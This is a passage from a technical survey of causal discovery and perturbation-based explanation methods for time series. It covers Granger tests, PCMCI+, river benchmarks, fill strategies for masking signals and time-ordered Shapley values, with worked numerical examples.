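Granger's definition concerns prediction and does not mention interventions, so the two can come apart. The river in the next valley passes the test unless the rainfall is also on record. Butler and colleagues describe a system without noise in which $X$ drives $Y$ but not the reverse:

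$$X_t = 3.9\,X_{t-1}(1 - X_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = 3.7\,Y_{t-1}(1 - Y_{t-1} - 0.2\,X_{t-1})$$

Two consecutive values of $Y$ determine $X$. Butler and colleagues warn that the test may therefore report a false arrow from $Y$ to $X$, which seems possible if the regressions are linear and predict $X$ poorly from its own past. A test flexible enough to learn these equations would instead miss the only real arrow, from $X$ to $Y$. The past of $Y$ already determines $X$ and so predicts $Y$ perfectly, which means that adding the past of $X$ cannot improve the prediction. Most real systems are noisy enough to make this extreme case rare.

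### PCMCI+ step by step

Runge's method, PCMCI+, finds both lagged and same-moment arrows. It adapts the PC algorithm, which *Causal SHAP* used on tables. The main difficulty is autocorrelation, the tendency of a channel to resemble its own recent past. If today's temperature is close to yesterday's, anything related to one will also be related to the other, and ordinary tests confuse the two. The method works as follows:

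1. For each channel, list all readings up to a maximum delay as possible causes. Remove those unrelated to the channel's present value. Test the rest again with the strongest other candidate held fixed, then the two strongest, and so on, removing any that become independent. For the room's temperature, $T_{t-1}$ and $H_{t-1}$ survive, the latter because it affects the temperature through $H_t$.
2. Draw arrows from the survivors, and join every pair of same-moment readings with a line that has no direction yet.
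3. Test every link again, holding fixed the survivors for both of its ends and various same-moment neighbours. With $H_t$ fixed, $H_{t-1}$ reveals nothing more about $T_t$, so that arrow disappears.
4. Give the same-moment lines a direction where the tests allow it. Only $H_t$ now connects $H_{t-1}$ with $T_t$. If $T_t$ influenced $H_t$, then $H_{t-1}$ and $T_t$ would be two separate causes of $H_t$, and fixing $H_t$ would make them dependent. In step 3, fixing it made them independent, so the arrow must run from $H_t$ to $T_t$.

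The heater's own past made the last step possible. This fits Runge's simulations, in which PCMCI+ found the direction of more same-moment arrows as autocorrelation increased, while the methods he compared it with found fewer. PCMCI+ may still leave some lines without a direction. A correction in October 2026 changed the rule for when step 1 stops, so implementations based on the original paper may need updating.

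Runge proves that PCMCI+ is correct with unlimited data if several conditions hold. There must be no hidden common causes, no measurement error and no selection of cases. The arrows and equations must stay the same over time, and the maximum delay considered must be at least as long as the longest real one. Effects must not cancel out exactly. For example, if a thermostat kept a room at exactly the same temperature, the tests could not detect the heater's influence.

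Granger's test needs most of the same conditions for its arrows to be causal, and it also needs readings frequent enough for every effect to appear at least one step after its cause. Butler and colleagues point out that nobody can test for hidden common causes from the data alone. LPCMCI, an extension of PCMCI, allows for them and marks them with a two-headed arrow, but it does not identify the hidden cause and takes much more computation.

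### A daily effect in weekly data

Suppose a high pollen count sends more people to hospital on the following day. To keep the arithmetic simple, let pollen vary independently from day to day, and measure both quantities so that their daily variance is 1:

$$V_d = 0.8\,P_{d-1} + \text{noise}$$

In daily data, visits have a correlation of 0.8 with the previous day's pollen and none with the same day's. The delay is plain.

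Suppose the hospital publishes only weekly totals. Visits from Tuesday to Sunday depend on pollen from Monday to Saturday of the same week, and only Monday's visits depend on pollen from the previous week, on Sunday. Six sevenths of the effect therefore falls within the same week. Weekly visits have a correlation of $0.8 \times 6/7 \approx 0.69$ with the same week's pollen and $0.8 \times 1/7 \approx 0.11$ with the previous week's. In the weekly data, pollen and its effect on visits look almost simultaneous, even though the effect comes a day later.

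A Granger test with one lag would need about three years of these weekly totals for a 50% chance of detecting the effect. PCMCI+ would detect the strong same-week link, but if it missed the weak lagged link, it could not determine whether pollen causes hospital visits or the reverse.

The result is worse if the analyst keeps only each Sunday's reading. Suppose pollen now has a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next. Leaving out Saturday's data makes Saturday's pollen a hidden common cause of Sunday's pollen and Sunday's visits. The two Sunday readings then have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, even though setting Sunday's pollen to zero would not change Sunday's visits.

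Butler and colleagues note that modest downsampling can smooth out irrelevant fluctuations and make effects easier to detect. The sampling interval must still be shorter than the delay between cause and effect.

### Which of the table's conditions fail?

Time series meet some of the conditions that CALIME places on a table and break others.

| Condition | One long record | Many short curves |
|---|---|---|
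| Columns with a fixed meaning | Holds for fixed delays | Fails unless the curves are aligned |
| Independent rows | Fails | Holds if each curve comes from a different person or machine |
| A single regime | Often fails | Often fails |
| Few variables | Depends on channels and delays | Usually fails for single readings |
| No hidden common causes | Seldom holds | Seldom holds |
| No feedback | Not needed if the loop takes at least one step | Same |
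| Values that can be set separately | Depends on what the channel measures | Same |

**Independent rows.** Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, and even separate readings repeat much of the same information. In Runge's standard simulation, each channel has 500 readings, and the correlation between consecutive readings is up to 0.95. At 0.95, 500 readings from two unrelated channels are equivalent to about $500 \times (1 - 0.95^2)/(1 + 0.95^2) \approx 26$ independent ones for testing whether the channels are correlated. Tests that treat all 500 as independent will find many false links. PCMCI+ reduces this problem by holding the histories of both channels fixed, but CALIME's search has no such step.

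A single window graph describes one regime, a period in which causal relationships and their delays stay the same. Many time series span several regimes. A river carries water downstream faster when it is full, so the delay between two stations changes with the weather. García-García and colleagues list similar shifts in economic data, where a relationship that holds during a recovery may disappear in a crisis. An analyst can split the record and use a separate graph for each regime, but this leaves less data for each graph.

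With ten channels and delays of up to five steps, the causal graph has 60 nodes, 500 possible lagged arrows into the present, and 45 same-moment pairs. This is far fewer than for pixels but already more than for CALIME's largest table.

**Values that can be set separately.** According to Schlegel and Seidl, changing a series at one point may require matching changes elsewhere to keep it realistic. The causal model accounts for these changes if the reading at that point is a cause of later readings. For example, warming a room at three o'clock makes it warmer at ten past three, because the air and walls hold the heat.

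In a heart trace, by contrast, the heart produces each voltage reading, just as the scene produces neighbouring pixels, and one reading does not cause the next. If someone briefly disconnects the electrode, the trace goes flat, but the next heartbeat looks the same as it would have otherwise. The channels of a heart recording also show the same heart from different angles, so much of their correlation has a common cause. PCMCI+ would still output arrows from each reading to later ones, and those arrows could help a sampler produce realistic curves. But they would not describe the effect of an intervention, which would require a variable for the state of the heart.

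### How often does causal discovery find the right graph?

Rivers are an unusually good test for causal discovery methods because maps show which way the water flows. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) collects five years of 15-minute readings from 666 measuring stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The team used official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia to build a graph of which station lies upstream of which, then checked every arrow by hand. The methods had to recover small parts of this graph from the amount of water alone.

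The table shows results for groups of five stations in eastern Germany. The score is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a real arrow above an absent one, so guessing gives .50. "Chains" are stations in a single line. In the last column, the researchers removed a station that fed several others, which creates a hidden common cause.

| Method | Random groups | Chains | Hidden common cause |
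|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger regression | .80 | .75 | .72 |
| VARLiNGAM | .75 | .77 | .70 |
| PCMCI, linear test | .65 | .74 | .64 |
| DYNOTEARS | .61 | .56 | .53 |
| Larger river is downstream | .75 | .70 | .66 |
| Next larger river is downstream | .64 | .77 | .58 |

VARLiNGAM infers the direction of arrows from noise that is not bell-shaped, and DYNOTEARS searches for the graph that best fits the data. The last two rows ignore time and use only each station's average flow. The first still beats PCMCI on random groups, and the second does as well as any causal method on chains. Stein and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to changing delays and to rain, which reaches many stations at once. They tested PCMCI, which handles same-moment arrows differently from its successor, PCMCI+. They report each method at its best settings, which nobody could choose without knowing the true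 graph, so the scores are probably optimistic.

Training on other rivers helps. Stein and colleagues took a neural network trained on simulated series and trained it further on Bavarian rivers. When tested on eastern Germany, it beat the best earlier method on half of the tasks. *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (2026) takes a similar approach and reaches .85 on groups of five nearby stations, against .81 for the Granger regression. This approach requires a second region with a known graph, and a hospital explaining its heart monitor would have no equivalent. General forecasting models are not yet a substitute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) found that one of the best could suggest arrows without extra training, but too unreliably for practical use.

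Most other benchmarks use simulated data. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods in more than 110,000 runs on data that broke common assumptions in eight ways. Neural networks usually came first, but no method was best throughout. Adding a trend and a seasonal cycle to linear data made every method markedly worse, which matters because nearly all series of sales, temperatures and hospital admissions have both.

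Simulations can also make a method look better than it is. If effects tend to vary more than their causes, a method can infer the causal order from the variances. In one example from *Composable Causality* (2026), DYNOTEARS recovered the graph perfectly from raw data but misplaced most of the arrows after rescaling removed this clue. Yi and colleagues found no consistent drop in accuracy after rescaling, and in their nonlinear data it even helped DYNOTEARS. The size of the problem therefore seems to depend on the simulation.

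A cautious analyst may prefer *Causal-Audit* (2026), which checks a dataset for violated assumptions before any search begins and can reject it. It rejected 78% of severely unsuitable datasets, and the rate of false arrows was 62% lower among the datasets it accepted.

### What a wrong graph does to an explanation

Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, use a discovered causal graph to explain why a forecast went badly wrong. Their method finds arrows among the channels, the target and the forecast error, then fits an equation with additive noise for each of these variables. To measure how much a channel contributed to an unusual error, it replaces that channel's noise with random draws and checks how much less unusual the error becomes. It uses Shapley values to average this change over different combinations of channels, and sums each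 channel's scores over all delays.

In the researchers' main simulation, $X_1$ and $X_3$ influence $X_2$, which influences the target $X_4$, each with a delay of one step. They added a large shock to $X_1$ and asked which channel was responsible for the resulting forecast error. Using a graph from a version of PCMCI, their method correctly gave $X_1$ the highest score. LIME and four other methods almost never did, and most of them chose $X_2$. Choosing $X_2$ would be reasonable if the question were which channel a good forecaster of $X_4$ would rely on most.

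They also applied the method to a dam in Japan, where it attributed the five largest inflow forecast errors mainly to two places upstream. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true causes. A simple score of how unusual each channel was, which used no causal graph, ranked the same two places highest.

To see how much errors in the graph matter, Yokoyama and colleagues gave the method a graph with one, two or three false arrows. They used a version of the simulation without delays and shocks of three sizes:

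| Size of shock | One false arrow | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .66 | .66 | .65 |
| 0.7 | .85 | .85 | .85 |
| 0.9 | .99 | .99 | .99 |

The values are the share of cases in which the method identified the right channel. False arrows made almost no difference, although there is no column for the correct graph. But the test is mild. Four variables form six pairs, and three of these already had arrows, so at most three could be added. Because the graph had to stay free of loops, an added arrow could only run from $X_1$ or $X_3$ to $X_4$, which agrees with the true order, or connect $X_1$ and $X_3$, which are independent. The fitted equations can give such arrows a weight close to zero, as with the false arrows between unrelated genes.

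Missing and reversed arrows are more serious, as the equations of the same simulation show:

$$X_2 = 3.8\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_3 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_4 = 3.8\,X_2 + \text{noise}$$

A shock of 0.9 to $X_1$ raises $X_2$ by 3.42 and $X_4$ by about 13. With the correct graph, the equation for $X_2$ accounts for the 3.42, and only the noise of $X_1$ looks unusual. If the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ is missing, the 3.42 becomes unexplained noise in $X_2$. No path then leads from $X_1$ to $X_4$, so $X_1$ scores exactly zero and the rise in $X_4$ is attributed to $X_2$ instead. Reversing the arrow has the same result. In both cases the causal method makes the same mistake as LIME, and its scores don't reveal that the graph is wrong.

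## Replacing part of a time series

Most explainers for time series avoid the risk of a wrong causal graph by not using one. They replace part of the series and observe how the output changes, as LIME does with the segments of an image. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, write the general form of such a perturbation as

$$x'_t = m_t\,x_t + (1 - m_t)\,b_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the reading at time $t$, and $b_t$ is the fill that replaces it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 where the method keeps the reading and 0 where it replaces it. Some methods also allow mask values between 0 and 1.

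### What a fill adds to a signal

Like a segment of a photograph, a stretch of a signal has no value that means "absent". Suppose five readings rise steadily from 10 to 18, in a series that averages 5, and a method replaces the middle three (all the numbers are invented):

| Fill | The five readings | Steps at the two edges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | +2, +2 |
| Zero | 10, 0, 0, 0, 18 | −10, +18 |
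| Average of the series | 10, 5, 5, 5, 18 | −5, +13 |
| Average of the stretch | 10, 14, 14, 14, 18 | +4, +4 |
| Noise | 10, 3, 9, 1, 18 | −7, +17 |
| Values from another series | 10, 7, 6, 7, 18 | −3, +11 |
| Straight line | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | +2, +2 |

Replacing part of a heart trace with zeros produces a flat line, which is also what a monitor shows when an electrode comes loose or the heart pauses. A classifier that detects pauses may respond more to the flat line than to the loss of the original readings. Many programs first rescale each series to an average of zero, so filling with the average is the same as filling with zeros. Noise can resemble muscle movement in a heart trace or a fault in an engine recording. Values from another patient form a realistic curve, but the splice creates a jump at each edge. It can also put two beats unusually close together, which looks like an early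 heartbeat.

Huang and colleagues use a straight line between the values $x_s$ and $x_e$ at the two ends of the stretch, because it creates no jumps:

$$b_t = x_s + \frac{t - s}{e - s}\,(x_e - x_s)$$

Replacing a stretch with a straight line removes peaks and dips but not a steady rise. In the table, the line reproduces the original readings exactly. If a classifier relied on that rise, masking it this way would leave the output unchanged, and the stretch would get a score of zero.

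### Switching segments on and off

TS-MULE and LIMESegment adapt LIME directly, using stretches of the series as segments. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio point out in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives* that earlier adaptations used fixed-length windows. LIMESegment, which Torty Sivill and Peter Flach introduced in 2022, looks for homogeneous stretches instead. TS-MULE, from Udo Schlegel and colleagues, offers six ways to segment the series.

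TS-MULE replaces a switched-off segment with simple values such as zeros or an average. LIMESegment can also use a background signal built from frequencies that persist through the series. This preserves a steady rhythm across the gap, but if the classifier relies on that rhythm, the explanation won't attribute its effect to any segment. Both methods preserve the order and shape of the readings inside each kept segment, but not the links between segments, because they leave kept segments unchanged when they replace another.

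As in images, the segment borders affect the scores. When Huang and colleagues used segments of equal length in their own method, its explanations became clearly worse on two datasets. Even with fixed borders, the ranking of segments may not be unique. *Sparseness Optimized Feature Importance for Time Series Classification* (2026) orders segments so that masking them in that order harms the model's performance as much as possible, and proves that several orders can be equally good. For example, if a classifier needs both halves of a peak, masking either half first reduces performance by the same amount.

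### Learned masks

Dynamask, which Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced in 2021, does not need segments. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes how it learns a separate mask value for every reading, with a penalty that keeps the unmasked area small. In outline, it looks for the mask that minimises

$$\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_t m_t$$

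where $f$ is the model and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The learned mask is the explanation, since a reading keeps a value near 1 only if replacing it would change the output. The search normally follows the model's gradients, so the model is not strictly a black box.

Dynamask replaces masked readings with values from a smoothed copy of the series, such as a moving average. With an average over three readings, masking only the spike in 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 gives 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, so a third of the spike remains. Masking every reading gives 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, which spreads the spike out without removing it. Smoothing barely alters slow changes, and it leaves a steady rise unchanged (except at the ends of the series). Dynamask can therefore show that a model relies on fast detail, but it may miss reliance on a trend.

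### Drawing the replacement from a generator

FIT (2020) and WinIT (2023) use a learned generator to draw a replacement that fits the readings they keep. FIT compares the model's predicted probabilities before and after it redraws one reading. If $\tilde{x}$ is the series with the new reading, the comparison is

$$\text{score} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \tilde{x})}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outcomes. If the predicted probability of illness falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is $0.9\log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. WinIT adds up such changes over a window of time, so it also captures delayed effects on later predictions.

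These replacements preserve the links the generator has learned between readings and between channels. They follow the conditional sampling rule again and have the same drawback as inpainting. Suppose consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.95, and a fever has raised the last two readings to 2 standard deviations above average. If the generator redraws the last reading from the one before it, the new value will average 1.9, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so the output will hardly change even if the model uses only that reading.

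Redrawing a longer stretch leaves the generator with less information. With a gap of 10 readings, the average for the last reading falls to $0.95^{10} \times 2 \approx 1.2$, and with a gap of 50 it falls to about 0.15. Widening the gap therefore removes the fever, but the score then applies to the whole stretch.

According to *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods*, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask are better suited to separating direct from mediated influence than TS-MULE or the usual form of SHAP.

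### Replacing single readings

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, treat every reading of every channel as a separate player in a Shapley calculation. An absent reading takes its channel's average from the training data. The method explains forecasts after the real outcome $y$ is known, using the value function

$$v(S) = -\big(y - \hat{y}_S\big)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_S$ is the forecast when only the readings in $S$ are present. A positive score means that a reading made the forecast more accurate, not that it made the forecast higher.

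One of the paper's datasets has 14 weather channels over 24 hours. Each of the 336 readings is a player, which gives $2^{336}$ combinations, so TempShap samples instead of evaluating them all. It sets every reading to its average, restores the readings one at a time in random order, and records how much each one improves the forecast. It repeats this in the reverse order and averages the results.

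Filling in absent readings with averages ignores how each reading relates to its neighbours. The temperature can drop sharply for one hour of a heatwave, and halfway through the sampling, about half of the input consists of averages. A forecasting model may respond to the resulting jagged curve much as image classifiers responded to black squares.

Even so, TempShap located planted signals well. In artificial data, one channel mattered only at positions 8 to 11 of the input and another only at 16 to 19. The centres of their importance should have been 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap put them at 9.7 and 17.0.

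Another test used two channels that were noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.98. Removing one copy at a time attributed to the pair only 50% of what the model lost when both were missing, because the remaining copy still carried the signal. TempShap attributed 104% to the pair. Exact Shapley values attributed about 347% to the pair when the players were whole channels instead of single readings, so the result also depends heavily on the choice of players.

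Zhao and colleagues then used real data to test which ranking of readings was best. They masked readings in ranked order and considered a ranking better if the forecast got worse sooner. The other rankings came from removing one reading at a time and from PAX-TS, which changes each reading locally and measures the response. They trained three types of model three times each on three datasets, for 27 runs in total.

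| Fill used in the test | TempShap beats PAX-TS | TempShap beats one-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 24 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Conditional average, given the kept readings | 3 of 27 | 11 of 27 |

On one dataset, the conditional fill often predicted the missing readings less accurately than their plain averages did. Even without that dataset, TempShap beat one-at-a-time removal in only 5 of 18 runs. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why. Their estimates of when a channel matters were more stable. Computing the scores with a conditional fill moved the centre of importance by about one time step or less in eight of nine cases.

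### Events instead of segments

A score for "readings 40 to 60" does not reveal whether the model responded to a peak, a slope or something else. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2025), in *LOMATCE*, describe a version of LIME whose surrogate uses events instead of segments. A later paper by the same group, Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, sets out the algorithm:

1. Make many copies of the series and replace random stretches with zeros, the average of the stretch, the average of the series, or random values.
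2. Give each copy a weight according to its distance from the original.
3. List the events in every copy. Rises and falls have a start, a duration and an average slope, while peaks and troughs have a time and a height.
4. Group similar events into clusters, such as "steep rises near the start".
5. Count how many events from each cluster occur in each copy, and fit a weighted linear surrogate to these counts.

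The explanation can then be, for example, that a steep early rise increased the output. Readings outside a replaced stretch keep their order and shape, but this also means the replacement has no effect on them.

The fill can also create events. In the ramp at the start of this section, filling with zeros turns a steady rise into a steep fall followed by an even steeper rise. LOMATCE shows only events from the original series, so it won't show the artificial fall. But if a cluster contains both real and artificial rises, its score will reflect both.

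An early version of the method compared zeros and averages as replacement values on 100 series from each of two datasets. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with averages on heartbeats, and 0.64 and 0.44 on hand movements. Mekonnen and colleagues suggest that zeros may preserve the model's local behaviour better. However, as with CALIME's $R^2$, each figure comes from a different neighbourhood, so the comparison is weak evidence. In the 2026 paper, the surrogates' average $R^2$ on six datasets ranged from about 0.50 to 0.83, so in the worst cases they left a large share of the black box's behaviour unexplained.

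### Distance between signals that shift or stretch

Step 2 of LOMATCE needs a distance between two series. The ordinary distance compares the readings at the same position, so a small delay can make two nearly identical heartbeats look very different. Dynamic time warping instead allows one reading to match several neighbouring readings in the other series, as long as the matches stay in order. For series $a$ and $b$, it fills in a grid of costs:

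$$D(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The last cell of the grid is the distance. LOMATCE uses a faster approximation and converts a distance $d$ into a weight of $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$.

Suppose the original series is a short pulse: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Altered series | Ordinary distance | Warping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse one step later | 1.41 | 0 |
| Pulse cut to a single reading | 1.41 | 0 |
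| Pulse at half its height | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Pulse erased | 1.73 | 3 |

Warping changes which copies count as local. The half-height pulse is the closest copy under the ordinary distance, where delaying the pulse by one step is almost as large a change as erasing it. Under the warping distance, the delayed pulse is identical to the original, which makes sense if exact timing is irrelevant to the class.

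Warping can ignore changes that matter to the classifier. Filling two of the original pulse's three readings with zeros would produce the shortened pulse, and warping would still give this copy the full weight of 1, whereas the ordinary distance with $\sigma = 2$ would give it 0.61. *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models* notes that the speed or scale of an action can determine the class. Some dangerous heartbeats, for instance, are recognisable by their width. For a classifier that measures width, the shortened pulse is not a close neighbour of the original. Analysts can limit how far the matching stretches, but they have to know which shifts and stretches are harmless for the task.

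Distance also doesn't measure plausibility, since a copy can be close to the original and still contain a jump that no real signal would have. Methods based on Shapley values, including TempShap, don't use a distance, so even a fully masked series counts toward the explanation.

### Segments chosen by shape

ShapeX, the method of Huang and colleagues, chooses its segments with shapelets, which are short curves typical of the data. It learns a few shapelets from labelled series, training them to help predict the class, to resemble real segments and to differ from one another. It then slides each shapelet along the series it is explaining and marks the segments where the match exceeds a threshold. Each marked segment becomes one player in a Shapley calculation, and ShapeX replaces absent segments with a straight line. The shape within a segment is therefore kept or removed as a whole, but removing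 one segment does not change the others.

The same shape can have a different meaning in a different series. A spike in heart rate is less alarming during exercise than at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, therefore add a second network that summarises the whole series and adjusts the strength of each match:

$$A'_{t,k} = w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1 + \alpha c_t)$$

Here $A_{t,k}$ measures how well pattern $k$ matches at time $t$. The weight $w_k$ reflects how relevant that pattern is in this series, $c_t$ is a time-varying context signal, and $\alpha$ sets the influence of that signal. CoLaX keeps stretches where $A'$ is high enough and scores them as ShapeX does, by filling them with straight lines and using the black box's own outputs. The context affects which stretches the method tests, not how it scores them. Readings outside the candidate stretches stay unchanged.

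Zhang and colleagues used four artificial datasets in which the class of a series depends on the number or type of short patterns in it. The patterns are either as tall as the surrounding signal or taller. A fifth dataset consists of heart traces with the regions that matter for diagnosis marked. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well high-scoring readings coincide with the inserted patterns or marked regions, with 1 being a perfect match.

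| Method | Number, same height | Number, taller | Type, same height | Type, taller | Heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | .168 | .148 | .141 | .150 | .305 |
| Dynamask | .325 | .351 | .139 | .260 | .328 |
| ShapeX | .641 | .811 | .610 | .679 | .723 |
| CoLaX | .933 | .977 | .723 | .920 | .741 |

The context seems to help on the artificial data. When the researchers replaced it with fixed weights for each pattern, the average over the four datasets fell from .888 to .637. On heart traces, the gain over ShapeX is small, and ShapeX did better on separate measures of precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that data built from inserted patterns may favour methods that look for patterns. They also note that CoLaX learns its patterns independently of the black box, so it may miss a feature that only the black box uses.

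The choice of segments mattered much more than the fill in these tests. When Huang and colleagues used zeros instead of straight lines as the fill in ShapeX, its score on heart traces fell only from .72 to .71. Removing the part of the network that refines the shapelets reduced the score to .21. But these scores measure agreement with the marked regions, not how much either fill disturbed the classifier.

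### Are these perturbations causal interventions?

Huang and colleagues claim that most explainers for time series reveal only correlations, while ShapeX performs causal interventions. Their argument treats keeping or masking a segment as a treatment and the model's output as the outcome. If $x_S$ is the series with only the segments in $S$ present, the average effect of keeping segment $n$ is

$$\tau_n = \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(x_{S \cup \{n\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

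With the Shapley weights for $S$, this is the Shapley value by definition. The usual obstacles to measuring a causal effect are absent because the explainer selects which segments to mask. Nothing about the series can influence that selection the way parental wealth influenced both schooling and income.

The claim is correct for the model's output, but it is not specific to ShapeX. According to the abstract, the causal interpretation comes from the shapelets, but the proof never uses them and would work equally well for segments of equal length filled with zeros, or for LIME's grey superpixels. One of the listed conditions is that a segment's effect does not depend on whether the other segments are masked. This is odd, because every difference inside the average would then be the same and averaging would be unnecessary. The proof does not need this condition.

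The effect also depends on what replaces the segment. ShapeX measures the effect of replacing it with a straight line, and a different fill would be a different treatment. For the steady rise described at the start of this section, the straight line has exactly zero effect, even if the classifier uses only that rise.

None of this establishes a causal effect in the process that produced the signal. Huang and colleagues describe the region that ShapeX highlights in a dataset of finger-bone outlines as "the true biomechanical determinant of class labels". Masking part of an outline can show that the classifier's output depends on that part, but not what determines how a bone matures. Zhang and colleagues use almost the same perturbations but call their explanations correlational rather than causal. They mean the process behind the data, so the two groups disagree less than their wording suggests.

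The two effects can differ greatly, as a heartbeat shows. The sharp spike in a heart trace, called the QRS complex, appears when the main chambers activate, and the gentler T wave follows as they recover. Suppose the spike contributes 0.5 to a classifier's output and the T wave contributes 0.4. Replacing the spike with a straight line lowers the output by 0.5 and leaves a trace of a heart that recovers without having activated. If the beat had not occurred, both waves would have been missing and the output would have been 0.9 lower. To reproduce that drop, a perturbation of the spike would also have to remove the T wave.

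## Carrying a change forward in time

As with the heartbeat, a change at one time often affects what happens later. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends changing the series at one time, then modeling the effect on the rest of the series, and only then running the classifier again. The paper's example is an app for people with type 2 diabetes. Eating fewer carbohydrates at lunch lowers blood glucose in the afternoon, so an explanation that changes the meal but keeps the afternoon readings is implausible.

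### Two readings

The smallest possible example has an earlier reading $X_1$ and a later reading $X_2$, both with an average of zero. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that

$$X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + \text{noise}$$

and that we observe $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 2.6$. The equation predicts 1.6, so the noise is 1.0. The black box returns $X_2$ and ignores $X_1$. What would it have returned if $X_1$ had been 0? The answer depends on what happens to $X_2$:

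| Treatment of the later reading | $X_2$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as observed | 2.6 | 0 |
| Recompute it with its own noise | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Recompute it without noise | 0 | −2.6 |

The first row gives the direct effect, which TS-MULE and ShapeX are meant to measure when they replace one segment and keep the others. The second row gives the total effect in this particular series. A sampler like CALIME's would produce the third row, which overstates the total effect because 1.0 of the original 2.6 did not come from $X_1$. A generator like FIT's would not return it either. If it redraws $X_1$ to fit the observed $X_2$, $X_2$ stays at 2.6 and the output does not change.

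In a longer series, the gap between the direct and total effects depends on how many readings follow the changed one. Suppose a model averages ten readings, each equal to 0.8 times the previous one plus noise. Raising any single reading by 1 and holding the others fixed raises the output by 0.1. If the later readings respond, raising the first by 1 also raises the second by 0.8, the third by 0.64 and so on, so the output rises by about 0.45. Raising the last reading by 1 still adds only 0.1, because no readings follow it. The total effects are therefore largest at the start, even though the model weights all ten readings equally, and a user who mistook them for direct effects would wrongly conclude that the model gives more weight to early readings.

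### Dividing the output between an earlier and a later reading

Total effects cannot serve as shares of the output. Setting $X_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1.6 and setting $X_2$ to 0 lowers it by 2.6, for a total of 4.2, but the output is only 2.6 above its average. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output and its average. The table gives the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$, in that order, for the example and for a variant in which a hidden common cause produces the same correlation.

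| Shapley values | $X_1$ influences $X_2$ | A hidden cause drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0 and 2.6 | 0 and 2.6 |
| Causal, all orders | 0.8 and 1.8 | 0 and 2.6 |
| Causal, time order only | 1.6 and 1.0 | 0 and 2.6 |
| Conditional, time order only | 1.6 and 1.0 | 1.6 and 1.0 |

When $X_1$ influences $X_2$, the symmetric causal values split the indirect effect of 1.6 equally between the two readings.

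If only the time order counts, $X_1$ receives its total effect of 1.6 and $X_2$ receives 1.0, which equals its noise. In a chain like this one, each reading's time-order score includes the part of the reading that earlier readings did not predict and the later effects of that part.

Heskes and colleagues say the choice between the symmetric and asymmetric versions depends on the context. They cite a theory that people judge causes by imagining several possible orders of events, which favours the symmetric values. They also cite research suggesting that people mostly credit or blame the root cause in a chain of events over time, which favours the asymmetric ones. They recommend combining the restricted orders with draws under an intervention (third row), because conditional sampling still credits $X_1$ when a hidden cause drives both readings (fourth row).

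### Time-ordered scores for brain recordings

Frye and colleagues tested the version in the fourth row on EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Each one-second recording has 178 readings. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a recording falls either entirely inside a seizure or entirely outside one. A recurrent neural network, which processes the readings one after another, classified 98.3% of the test recordings correctly. Frye and colleagues averaged the scores over the test set, so the results describe the model's general behaviour rather than one prediction.

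The ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole second and varied by less than a factor of ten. The time-ordered values were concentrated at the start and had fallen by a factor of about 100 after 25 readings, or 0.14 seconds. To check what these scores meant, Frye and colleagues trained separate networks on only the first reading, the first two, and so on. The networks' accuracy closely followed the running total of the time-ordered scores. The scores therefore indicate how soon a classifier has enough information to recognise a seizure, which would help someone designing an alarm.

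The comparison with ordinary Shapley values is less clear because those values used independent draws and all orders, while the asymmetric ones used conditional sampling and a single order. Some of the difference may therefore come from the sampling rule.

Each recording is an arbitrary excerpt from continuous brain activity, as Frye and colleagues point out, so starting it half a second later would presumably shift the credit to readings half a second later. The first 25 readings are therefore not special. As in a heart trace, one voltage does not cause the next. The early readings only provide information about the later ones, so the scores do not carry an effect forward in time.

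### Should an indirect influence count?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* takes the opposite view from Heskes and colleagues. It treats credit for an influence that passes through another reading as an error, and it sets two conditions for a good score:

1. **On-manifold evaluation.** If two models give the same output for every input that the data can contain, their inputs must receive the same scores.
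2. **Conditional separation.** An input must score zero if it provides no further information about the output once all the other inputs are known.

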